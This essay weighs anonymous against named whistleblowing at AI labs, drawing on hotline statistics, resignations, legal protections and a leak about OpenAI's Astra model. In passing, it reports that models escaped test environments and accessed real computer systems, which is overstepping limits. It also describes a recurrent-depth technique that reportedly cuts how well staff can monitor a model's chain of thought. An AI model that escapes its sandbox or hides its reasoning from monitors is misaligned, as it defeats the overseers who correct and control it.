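The gap is much larger than in the invented example, and in the opposite direction. Some of it may reflect differences in what named and anonymous reporters complain about. Employees withheld their names in 40% of reports about discrimination and 8% of reports about data privacy. Counting both named and anonymous reports, investigators upheld 32% of those about discrimination and 74% of those about data privacy. A leaked customer file is easier to confirm than a manager's reason for not promoting someone.

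The way people report matters too. At the median organization, 71% of online reports were anonymous, compared with 50% of telephone reports. Yet investigators upheld 39% of the online reports and only 33% of the telephone ones. If anonymity alone explained whether investigators could confirm a report, they should have upheld a smaller share of the online ones.

Investigators may also fail to confirm a true report because they can't ask the reporter follow-up questions. At the median organization, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system after reporting. NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for insufficient information, which probably include many anonymous reports. Counting those cases would make anonymous reports look less useful, though not necessarily less truthful.

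Even taken at face value, the figures are a weak argument for refusing anonymous reports. If an organization matched NAVEX's medians and received 100 reports, 55 would be anonymous and 45 named. Its investigators would uphold about 18 of the anonymous reports and 22 or 23 of the named ones. Accepting only named reports would raise the share upheld from about 41% to 50%, but the organization would lose the 18 confirmed anonymous cases, except any reported by employees who were willing to give their names. This calculation is rough because the medians come from different organizations and don't combine exactly.

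Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used NAVEX data to study how companies fare when employees make more internal reports. According to whistleblowing.co.za, they examined more than 1.2 million reports at 936 publicly traded US companies and found that companies with strong reporting systems were more profitable, had fewer major lawsuits, settled them for less, and had fewer employees going to regulators. It is uncertain whether the reporting systems caused these results, since a well-run company may both earn more and encourage its staff to speak up. The finding is also about how much employees use the systems, so it doesn't show whether anonymous reports are less accurate than signed ones.

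These findings may apply only loosely to leaks from AI labs. A company's investigators can read internal email and interview everyone involved, and a reporter usually can't. About half of the reports in NAVEX's data concern workplace conduct, and retail and health care top its list of industries. The category closest to rushed testing is probably product quality and safety, which makes up less than 1% of reports. Employees made 18% of these anonymously, and investigators upheld 69% of all reports in the category. There is little reason to expect similar figures at an AI lab, where managers may not regard a shortened test as wrongdoing.

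The biggest difference between anonymous hotline reports and the press's unnamed sources is that even the investigators don't know who left an anonymous report, while reporters know who most of their unnamed sources are. To the reporter, such a source is more like a hotline caller who signed the report. NAVEX's figure for anonymous reports therefore can't be used to estimate how often newspapers' unnamed sources are right.

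### When a second source adds nothing

When a source is in doubt, reporters usually look for another. In the invented example, an anonymous report was six times as likely when the lab had cut its testing than when it had not. If a second person reports independently at the same rates, the odds multiply by six again, from 6:4 to 36:4, and the chance that the claim is true rises from 60% to 90%.

If the second person merely repeats what the first one told them, the chance stays at 60%. They would have repeated a false claim just as readily as a true one, so their repeating it is no evidence either way. The same goes for anyone else who repeats it. Two people who misunderstood the same presentation aren't fully independent either, even if they never spoke to each other. A reporter can check whether sources are independent by asking each one how they know, but readers usually can't tell whether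 "two people familiar with the matter" learned it from the same colleague.

Aberdein recounts an extreme case from the 1890s, when the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published several pseudonymous articles defending its editor, Nathan Smith Davis, against charges of breaking the association's ethics code. The articles seemed to come from several doctors, but Davis turned out to have written many of them himself, and he had to resign.

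The number of sources is more informative for some claims than for others. Mills drew on more than two dozen people for her article on employees' doubts about their newest models. Each person knows their own doubts firsthand, so more sources give better evidence that the worry is common, although people who agree to talk to a reporter may not be typical. If they had instead said that a model failed a particular test, the number who had seen the results would matter much more.

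### What newsrooms require

News organizations have rules meant to catch some of these problems, and the Associated Press publishes its own. Its reporters may use an unnamed source only for information, not opinion or speculation, and only if the information is vital to the story and they can't get it on the record. The source must be reliable and in a position to know. A manager must know who the source is and approve the material. The agency normally wants more than one source, but in rare cases it accepts a single authoritative source whose account is so detailed that there is no question of its accuracy. The story must also explain why the source asked not to be named and, where relevant, describe the source's motive.

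The idea that an editor should vouch for unnamed authors dates back to at least 1833. Aberdein quotes the editors of a Boston medical journal, who promised that year that they knew who had written any anonymous article whose weight depended on the author's authority. They also warned that readers would have less confidence in such articles than in signed ones.

The rule against opinion would bar a newsroom from citing an unnamed AI lab employee who says only that the testing was "reckless", but would let it cite one who saw the schedule and says it allowed five days. A newsroom manager who knows the source's name can confirm that the source works at the lab and ask how they saw the schedule. A careful newsroom would also ask an outside specialist whether five days was unusual, without revealing the source's identity.

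Readers have only the finished story and its description of the source, so they can't see how thoroughly a newsroom followed its rules. "An employee who saw the test results" is far more informative than "a person familiar with the matter", but if only six people saw the results, the reporter may have to use the vaguer description.

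## Do named warnings achieve more than anonymous ones?

Even an accurate warning achieves nothing unless a manager, regulator or legislator acts on it. Browning, Scott, Svenkerud and Sørnes, who studied a whistleblower at Norway's national lottery, give the usual reasons for thinking that a name helps. *Whistleblowing, anonymity, and the Norwegian National Lottery* (2025), the National Communication Association's summary of their work, says that named whistleblowers often seem more credible, can be asked follow-up questions and may win more allies.

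Legislators especially need named sources. A committee can interview an unnamed insider in private, but for a public hearing it needs a witness whom members can question openly.

Martin nevertheless thinks that insiders are often far more effective when they leak anonymously. Once an employer knows who complained, he argues, everyone's attention shifts to that person, and the original problem may go unaddressed for months or years. Managers can spread rumors that a known whistleblower is a bad worker or mentally unstable. They can call an unknown leaker a traitor, but more specific accusations aren't believable when nobody knows who the leaker is.

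Named whistleblowers also tend to lose their access to information, while an undetected leaker can stay and disclose again. Martin cites Kathryn Flynn's study of Australian government employees worried about fraud in the national health insurance system. They expected senior officials and politicians to do nothing, so they kept up the pressure by leaking to the media regularly. At an AI lab, a source who stays could tell a reporter six months later whether managers had kept a promise to lengthen safety testing.

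Martin calls Edward Snowden "arguably the most effective leaker in history", but Snowden named himself within days, which makes him an awkward example for this argument. Martin accepts that this made the documents more credible. By then Snowden had copied them and handed them over, so he no longer needed his access. Few insiders can collect everything that matters before they go public.

Martin also lists people for whom anonymity is a poor choice. Employees who have already complained internally will be the obvious suspects when a story appears. Some people are bad at keeping secrets or hate lying. Others are safe in a new job, where they have little left to leak and may benefit more from the extra credibility of giving their name.

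### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build superintelligence. Mint reports that the post drew more than 125 million views.

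Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another current employee, wrote that AI could cause human extinction in the next few years (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). By the end of that week, two more safety researchers, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google, had publicly announced their resignations.

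Martin expects leaking to inspire more imitators than named whistleblowing, because colleagues see what happens to people who give their names. But Coxon's colleagues Hubinger and Marks spoke up without waiting to see what would happen to Coxon. They also took a smaller risk than a leaker would, since they gave only their opinions and published no test results.

Coxon's warning was mainly a judgment about risk, not a report of misconduct he had seen. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes his view that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners", which is a prediction about how companies behave. No internal document could settle whether he is right, so it matters a good deal who is making the prediction and what they know. Hubinger's figure similarly attracted attention because of his job, which readers would not have known if the figure had come from an unnamed "Anthropic employee".

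Even so, Hubinger's name shows only that someone well informed believes the 10% figure, not that the figure is right. If Coxon had instead claimed that Anthropic canceled a particular test in July, the test records would have mattered far more than his credentials.

Solender reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action after the resignation. Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. That story appeared four days after the resignation, too soon to tell whether the senators would have agreed without it.

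Congressional leaders were less moved. The House had four days of meetings left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote only on a narrow bill about data centers. One senior Democrat, who asked not to be named, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

Because Coxon had gone public, people could ask him what he wanted done. On NBC's *Meet the Press* that Sunday, he suggested that Congress let the leading labs regulate themselves while it worked on longer-term rules, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*. Three weeks later, he testified before the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that Menin rejected self-regulation. Coxon told the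 council that a "kill switch" for rogue AI systems might help for a while but that the labs needed to slow down.

The council was also considering a bill that would give whistleblowers part of any fine the city recovered from an AI company. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to appear after Menin's office warned it could subpoena them. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* describes Menin asking them to quantify the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable. A story based on unnamed sources might also have led to a hearing, but the council would still have needed someone to testify opposite the companies.

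Effects on the companies themselves are harder to find. In the week Coxon resigned, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might consider slowing its development of the most advanced AI, perhaps together with other labs. The public learned this from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, according to Mint. But OpenAI had already slowed parts of its development, and over the summer both companies had disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and accessed real computer systems. Altman may have been reacting to those incidents.

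The broad slowdown that Coxon wanted had not happened by mid-November. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently released new frontier models. According to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), Anthropic also went public that week in an offering worth $81 billion. Coxon stood outside its headquarters with protesters and called the situation "insane".

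Some of the attention had moved from his warning to him, as Martin would have predicted. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reported that his father was a professor of medieval German literature and that he had won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. At Stanford in November, he called the OpenAI shares he still owned "blood money" but indicated he would keep them because he liked money. After people mocked him on social media, he promised to give the shares' value to AI safety organizations.

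Unlike his medals, his shares are relevant to his argument. Earlier coverage had emphasized the Anthropic stock he gave up, but readers also needed to know what he had kept to judge his motives.

Coxon's choice fits Martin's exceptions fairly well. Coxon had told his bosses about his concerns before he left, so they would have suspected him of any similar anonymous warning, and by resigning he had already given up the chance to leak again. Neither reason applies to a tester who still works at a lab and has never complained.

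### Successful cases and missing failures

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, has reviewed six cases in which the whistleblower's identity is known. It reports that all six people tried internal channels first, and that some change at the company followed in every case.

The changes vary a lot. Jack Poulson resigned from Google over a censored search engine it was secretly building for China, and Google later dropped the project. Shane Jones complained that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and sexualized pictures, and Microsoft updated some safety features but kept selling the product. The other four are Frances Haugen of Facebook, Timnit Gebru of Google, Lukasz Krupski of Tesla, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI without signing an agreement not to criticize it. Only Kokotajlo came from a company whose main business is frontier models.

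AIWI is sometimes careful about cause and effect. It claims that Poulson's campaign contributed to ending the search project, and says it doesn't know how directly Kokotajlo's case influenced later legislation. It did not ask the companies to confirm any of the accounts.

Six successes out of six is weaker evidence for giving one's name than it sounds, because reviewers can only write about whistleblowers they have heard of, and those whom a company ignored rarely become famous. Suppose 100 insiders give their names and companies change something in 10 cases. If journalists cover all 10 successes and only 5 of the 90 failures, a reviewer will find 15 cases and a success rate of 67%, although the true rate is 10%.

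Anonymous successes are missing too. If a lab quietly restores a canceled test after an unsigned complaint, outsiders may never learn of the complaint. Martin similarly writes that few cases of leaking in general are well documented, because the leakers stayed anonymous and never told their stories.

AIWI looked at more than 70 cases and published 22, the six with known identities and 16 in which insiders spoke anonymously through journalists. The anonymous cases come from a single year, while the named ones unfolded over several years and so have had longer to produce results. A fair comparison would start with every warning made in the same period, including those that failed, and follow each for the same length of time. It would also have to separate the effect of the name from the effect of the evidence.

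One of the 16 anonymous cases had large and quick effects. In August 2025, the press published the contents of a 200-page internal document in which Meta allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with minors. The leaker's name would have added little to the document. AIWI records that 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies and that the Senate opened an investigation. That response was at least as concrete as anything Congress did in the days after Coxon resigned.

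### A secret kept for 29 months

The Norwegian case was a different kind of success. Peer Jacob Svenkerud was communications director of Norsk Tipping, the national lottery, when he told the chairman of its board in 2007 that the chief executive was misusing company money. The chief executive left within six months. Norway's auditor general and the consulting firm Deloitte later confirmed the allegations. A newspaper finally named Svenkerud 29 months after his report.

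Meanwhile, the chief executive called the whistleblower the "unknown enemy", and journalists and colleagues tried to work out which of the 322 employees it was. Seventeen people besides Svenkerud knew, including a psychologist bound by confidentiality, and most of them rarely or never spoke to one another. According to the National Communication Association, the coauthors say that Svenkerud was the only one of those who knew who lied when asked who the whistleblower was. He recalled feeling alone throughout, despite the others' support.

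Svenkerud was a confidential source rather than a fully anonymous one. The chairman could question him and had authority over the chief executive, so Svenkerud did not need to persuade the public. An AI lab employee might do equally well with a board willing to overrule its chief executive, but will need outside help if the board approved the disputed decision.

The study should not make anyone too confident about keeping such a secret. Svenkerud co-wrote it, and researchers studying how people keep secrets for a long time would be unlikely to choose a case where the name came out within a week.

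People who go outside the organization have a harder task. Many fail, either because employers retaliate against them or because nobody listens. *How to Whistle-Blow: Dissensus and Demand* (2020) argues that they have a better chance if they turn their disclosure into a demand that other groups can adopt for their own reasons. Its example is Rudolf Elmer, a former Swiss banker whose disclosures became part of a wider campaign for tax justice.

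Coxon's call for a slowdown worked in roughly this way. Sanders could use it to argue for a pause, and the protesters outside Anthropic to argue for a ban on models that build their successors. Neither had to share all his views. Having a person to invite and quote probably made these alliances easier. But a leaked document can also unite people around a demand, and Martin advises leakers to look for allies among journalists and activists. A study of one whistleblower can't show how much the name contributed.

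### Letters with and without names

Insiders can also share the risk by writing together. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee who signed by name.

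The letter asked companies not to punish or silence employees who raised concerns about risk. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* quotes the letter's request for a "verifiably anonymous process" through which employees could reach the board, regulators and an independent organization.

The letter did not explain how anyone had verified the six unnamed signatories. It listed them only as current or former OpenAI employees, so readers had to trust that the named signatories, most of whom had worked at OpenAI, knew who they were. This required fairly little trust, because the letter mostly argued for better protections and relied little on private facts. But the unnamed signatures did add one claim that needed checking, which was that people still at OpenAI shared the concern.

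Dividing the work like this has clear advantages. The named signatories can give interviews and testify, as Kokotajlo was still doing at the New York hearing in October 2026, and current employees can add their support without identifying themselves to their managers. But reporters can't call those anonymous employees, who are best placed to say what is happening inside the company now.

"Pacing the Frontier", a statement published in July 2026, carried weight because well-known people signed it. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, a Greek report on Coxon's resignation, the signatories included Anthropic's cofounders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that society might need the option of more time to deal with AI's risks, and that competition made it hard for any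 company to slow down alone.

Signatures like these are easy to verify, because Amodei could have publicly denied signing within minutes of seeing his name. A lesser-known researcher might not notice a forged signature for days, and an unnamed one could not disown it without giving up anonymity. Amodei and Pachocki also help run the companies the statement is about, so they were not exposing anything the companies' leaders wanted hidden. Their names are useful mainly because people can later ask them what they have done to slow down, for example when their companies release the next model.

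## Does the risk of retaliation in a small industry justify anonymity?

Executives like Amodei risk little by signing a public call for caution. A tester who reveals that managers skipped a safety test could lose their job, unvested shares and the chance of similar work elsewhere.

Elliston thought that employees in this position could be justified in hiding their names. *Anonymity and whistleblowing* examines several arguments against the practice and defends it for its social benefits, mainly that it helps to correct wrongdoing.

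The risk of retaliation doesn't justify every anonymous complaint. The case for anonymity is strongest when the reported danger is serious and the employee would otherwise stay silent. It is weak if the employee has little to fear, or if nobody will act on a report without a named witness.

Elliston also denied that the accused have a right to face their accuser. *Whistleblower protection in the digital age* (Berendt and Schiffner, 2022) quotes another of his articles from 1982, which accepts that people have a right to protection from false accusations that could ruin them. He thought a proper investigation could satisfy that right if the results were widely published. He called it "a bully's challenge" when powerful people demand that a whistleblower come forward and face them. His answer works well for complaints to a regulator that can investigate, but less well for newspaper stories,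 which may not lead to an investigation with published findings that could clear the accused.

In *Pre-emptive Anonymous Whistleblowing*, Rocha and Song (2012) go further and argue that anonymity can create a duty to speak. Many writers hesitate to say that employees must blow the whistle, because employees who do so can lose their careers. Rocha and Song reply that anonymity reduces this risk, so employees who can report anonymously lose their best excuse for silence and are obliged to speak if the harm is severe enough.

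They use "pre-emptive" to mean that the employee goes straight to someone able to act, without first telling an immediate superior. Most accounts of whistleblowing hold that employees should complain internally first, even though this makes them obvious suspects if a regulator later asks questions.

The argument depends on how well the anonymity works. In an invented example, employees who give their names have a 60% chance of suffering retaliation. If managers have a 30% chance of identifying an anonymous employee, that employee's risk is 18% (0.3 × 0.6). If only three people knew about the test and managers have a 90% chance of identifying the employee, the risk is 54%. The duty Rocha and Song describe would therefore weaken in a very small team, because anonymity that barely reduces the risk can't make it much more reasonable to demand that somebody take that risk.

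### Would people who risk nothing speak too readily?

The risk of losing a job makes people hesitate to disclose without making them check their facts. It also deters people with little money more than people with a lot. A researcher with several million dollars in savings can publish a half-checked rumor under their own name, while a contractor who has a copy of the test schedule may be too afraid to send it to anyone.

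Anonymous sources also take risks. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found only four people who had sought anonymity. Two of them, Chelsea Manning and the intelligence contractor Reality Winner, lost it, and both went to prison.

The recipient can also screen out bad reports. Beri and Baker argue that even a large number of false tips does little damage unless some succeed. In the 2024 fiscal year, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, received almost 25,000 tips and gave awards to only 47 whistleblowers. The other tips weren't necessarily false, but an agency can receive thousands of useless tips without punishing anyone because of them.

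The objection is stronger against someone who posts an unsigned accusation online, because nobody checks it first. That is a good reason to use an intermediary, but it doesn't follow that the public needs the name.

### How employers respond

Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation; the figures are ranges because the facts of some cases are unclear. The most common forms were harassment (27–37%) and unjust dismissal (20–30%), and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing hurt the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

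A typical employee doesn't necessarily face these odds. The lists contain people whose warnings succeeded and became famous, and retaliation may be part of what made them famous. The lists would leave out people whose managers quietly fixed the problem, as well as people who were fired before anyone heard about their complaint, so the true rate could be lower or higher. Most of the organizations were also much larger than OpenAI or Anthropic, with a median of about 38,000 employees by the study's estimate.

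More whistleblowers seem to want anonymity than in the past. The National Communication Association reports that the share of US whistleblowers who wanted anonymity rose from 24% in 1980 to 58% in 2010, and that retaliation also increased significantly. Its summary doesn't identify the surveys, so it is hard to know whether researchers asked similar people the same question. Beri and Baker found that only 13% of the whistleblowers in their sample sought anonymity, but they think this is partly because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous.

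Employees who can see how their employer treated earlier critics don't have to rely on averages to judge their own risk. Delmas makes this point about Edward Snowden and the National Security Agency. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, had complained about the agency's domestic surveillance to his superiors, two inspectors general and the intelligence committees in Congress before he went to the press. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, dropped those charges just before the trial, and accepted a guilty plea to a misdemeanor. Delmas thinks Snowden had good reason to expect treatment no better than Drake's.

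People who reveal a skipped test at an AI lab are much less likely to face prison, so Delmas's argument for anonymity is weaker for them. But they too can look at what happened to others, and the two best-known of these people left OpenAI in April 2024.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him over an alleged leak. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June, he said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and had received a formal warning after he shared it with board members. According to Aschenbrenner, the alleged leak was a safety planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, which he considered normal practice. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of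 warning him again. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

OpenAI fired him, but outsiders can't tell which account of the reason is right. Both could be partly true, because managers who want to get rid of a critic may have little trouble finding a breach when the company's confidentiality rules are strict.

The evidence is better in Daniel Kokotajlo's case. He expected to lose vested equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI. In May, Vox revealed the terms OpenAI had been asking departing employees to accept, which also barred them from mentioning the agreement. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the threat to take back vested equity and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company promised not to take back vested equity and released most former employees from their commitment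 not to criticize it.

The documents in Kokotajlo's case show that OpenAI threatened to take people's equity, even if it never did. That threat could have silenced people who had good reason to speak, and the public would not have known why they were quiet.

### Four other labs and a lot of gossip

A researcher who has fallen out with OpenAI has only about four other labs to apply to, while a bank employee in the same position has dozens of other banks. The researcher's prospects therefore depend heavily on whether the labs decide independently. If each lab had a 50% chance of rejecting a known whistleblower and decided independently, the chance that all four would reject the researcher would be about 6%. If they all relied on the same gossip, it would be 50%.

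No public document shows that AI labs share a blacklist, and neither Aschenbrenner's case nor Kokotajlo's proves that they do. Beri and Baker call the industry "relatively tight-knit" and warn that whistleblowers may face serious social consequences. But their evidence is an essay in which Aschenbrenner describes a small circle of AI researchers in San Francisco and its rumors. The essay makes informal exclusion plausible but doesn't show how often it happens.

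Jan Leike, who helped lead Aschenbrenner's team, is a prominent counterexample. He resigned in May 2024, wrote that safety at OpenAI had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic less than two weeks later. But Leike was one of the best-known safety researchers in the world, and he had mostly offered criticism, not confidential documents. Aschenbrenner went on to start an investment fund and Kokotajlo a forecasting nonprofit, so their careers don't show whether another lab would have hired them.

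In 2010, the US Justice Department accused six technology companies, including Google and Apple, of secretly agreeing not to cold-call one another's employees with job offers, and the companies settled. The agreements show that employers can limit people's job options for years without their knowledge, though they weren't about whistleblowing. A whistleblower who gets no reply from three labs likewise has no easy way to find out why.

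Researchers shut out of frontier labs can still earn a living at universities, startups or government institutes. But losing access to the labs may matter a great deal to someone who joined one to make its models safer. The public also loses if the people most willing to raise an alarm can no longer see what happens inside the labs.

### When managers can guess who it was

Anonymity is more valuable in a small industry but less reliable on a small team. Berendt and Schiffner think some of the technical risks can be solved. For example, a reporting system can avoid recording the network address of the user's computer. Access logs and hidden marks in documents are harder to avoid because they are part of the employer's own security system. The biggest problem may be the content of the report, which can identify its author however securely it was sent. Veeneman adds that employers can often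 trace a disclosure to someone in a particular job because its details match that person's duties and expertise, even if the person never complained internally.

Berendt and Schiffner point out that these risks result partly from managers' choices, such as who can open a folder and whether the system records it. AI labs have good reasons to restrict access and keep records. The tighter security that Aschenbrenner wanted would help stop spies from stealing a model, but it would also make a worried tester easier to identify. Berendt and Schiffner recommend limiting who can see the logs. A lab could, for instance, let its security team use them to investigate a suspected theft but forbid managers to use them to identify who complained to a regulator.

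If managers will probably guess the source anyway, giving a name may be safer. Beri and Baker suggest that publicity can deter retaliation because everyone will notice it. An employee whom managers suspect but the public has never heard of lacks this protection. That employee may also struggle to prove that a dismissal was retaliation. Modern reporting systems can reduce this problem because, according to Berendt and Schiffner, they give anonymous reporters a credential or some other way to prove later that they wrote the report.

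### Who can afford to give a name?

Top researchers at AI labs may need anonymity less than almost any other employees. Curi reports that their scarcity gives them "enormous leverage over their employers". After some researchers spoke out against a political group that supports the AI industry, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped his plan to give it another $25 million. Staff also told Curi that they had helped persuade OpenAI to stop resisting regulation and cooperate more with state lawmakers.

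Much of this leverage is collective. More than 1,000 people backed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, and a lab can replace one tester far more easily than hundreds of researchers. The examples also involve opinions about policy, which labs tolerate far more readily than leaks, as OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October suggests. A famous researcher therefore has little need for anonymity when criticizing a lab's strategy, but may still have a lot to fear when revealing a confidential test result.

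Junior employees usually have less savings and less public work to show their next employer. Contractors can lose their work without a formal dismissal, because the company can decline to renew the contract. For foreign employees, the visa may be the biggest worry. People in the United States on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. That is very little time if only a few labs do the work they specialize in.

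In *Repercussions and responsibility*, Kenyon argues that the duty to blow the whistle should rise with a person's privilege and fall with their vulnerability. She objects that standard theories describe only one kind of whistleblower, someone who can safely complain to a manager first. This is easier for people with long service, high rank and credibility, who also tend to have advantages in the rest of society.

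Kenyon writes about the duty to report, not anonymity, but her reasoning extends to it. If a senior researcher and a contractor on the same team both know that managers hid a bad result, the researcher has a stronger duty to speak and a weaker excuse for staying anonymous. The contractor may have no duty to speak publicly. But if the contractor can safely report anonymously to a regulator, Rocha and Song's argument could mean that part of the duty remains.

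How vulnerable someone is depends on how much they would lose and how easily they could recover. Job titles are only a rough guide to this. A highly paid researcher may depend on a visa, and a junior employee may have a wealthy family or an offer from a university. Coxon gave up his Anthropic stock but still had his OpenAI shares.

### Would legal protection be enough?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of the companies that train the largest AI models. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people but is still pending. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

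| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers | Violations of federal law involving AI, serious dangers to public safety, public health or national security, and security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology |
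| Who may receive the report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, and people inside the company who can investigate |
| Anonymous internal process | Required of large developers | Not required |
| Disclosures to the press | Not protected | Not protected |

Anthropic's draft bill based its threshold for blocking a model on SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, and few employees could show that a single skipped test created a danger that great. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer commits to a test in its framework and managers skip it, a safety tester can report that as a violation.

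Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share the reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except anyone accused in them. This could help a tester whose manager is hiding a problem from the board. It is less useful if the board approved the decision being reported, or if only three people could have written the report.

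Many employees fall outside these rules. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he might not have counted as someone responsible for safety risks. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but rushing a test may not be illegal. The federal bill would fill some of these gaps. It would cover contractors, and it describes a kind of security lapse that closely matches Aschenbrenner's warning about stolen secrets. Employees who won a case under the bill could get their jobs back with double back pay.

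Anthropic's employees may have gained another form of protection when the company went public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, requires public companies to accept anonymous complaints from employees about accounting and auditing. A complaint that a safety test was too short would not normally qualify.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects someone who gives the same information to a reporter, an outside researcher or the public on X. European Union law offers broader protection. Berendt and Schiffner note that people who publicly disclose breaches of EU law anonymously still qualify for protection if they are later identified and suffer retaliation. They must meet certain conditions, such as having first gone to the authorities and seen no appropriate action, or having had good reason to believe that the public was in imminent danger.

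Martin doubts that employees should rely on legal protection. He argues that it often fails and seldom fixes the problem that led them to speak, so anonymous disclosure serves them better. One of his examples is Richard Boyle, an Australian tax official who revealed aggressive debt collection. In 2023, a court ruled that whistleblower law did not shield Boyle from prosecution for how he gathered his evidence. An AI lab employee could face a similar problem by copying test records before reporting what they show.

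Even with better laws, employees would have a reason to stay anonymous, because the laws mainly provide a remedy after the harm. An employee who wins a lawsuit may have spent two years without work, and an H-1B holder may have had to leave the country long before the verdict. The laws help even less when other labs refuse to hire a whistleblower. If a competitor hears that an applicant reported a former employer and never replies to the application, the applicant will struggle to prove why.

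Legal protection weakens the case for going to the press first. A safety tester in California can now report a broken testing promise to the attorney general, and SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law. It is reasonable to expect the tester to try that first unless it would be too slow or there is good reason to think the office would do nothing. SB 53 does not protect contractors, so a contractor who saw the same broken promise has a stronger case for speaking to a reporter anonymously.

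## What does an anonymous leaker owe to colleagues who may be blamed?

A contractor who talks to a reporter anonymously may stay safe only because managers suspect someone else. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after investigating a leak. All three deny that they were the source, and nobody has shown publicly who was.

### The report on Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, but would make it reveal less of its "thinking". Such models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Staff read these steps to find out why a model did something, and sometimes to stop it before it does harm.

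In this technique, known as recurrent depth, information passes through some of a model's layers more than once before the model produces the next piece of text. Normally, it passes through each layer only once. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that a model with 100 layers used twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, and cost less to run. But more of the reasoning may take place in numbers that people can't read.

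The report alarmed people outside the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). Others told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further. By 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) was asking OpenAI how it had assessed the effect of recurrent depth on oversight.

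The report's accuracy is still in dispute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed "confused reporting", according to TNW (2026). He also said that Astra's computation before each piece of text was at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's. The independent researcher Sebastian Raschka suspected that the journalist had misunderstood the technique, because reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress the chain of thought, and a larger model could have the same effect. However, in documentation for Astra quoted by Understanding AI, OpenAI admits a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's chain of thought. Monitoring therefore did become harder, although recurrent depth may not have been the main cause.

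### Three dismissals

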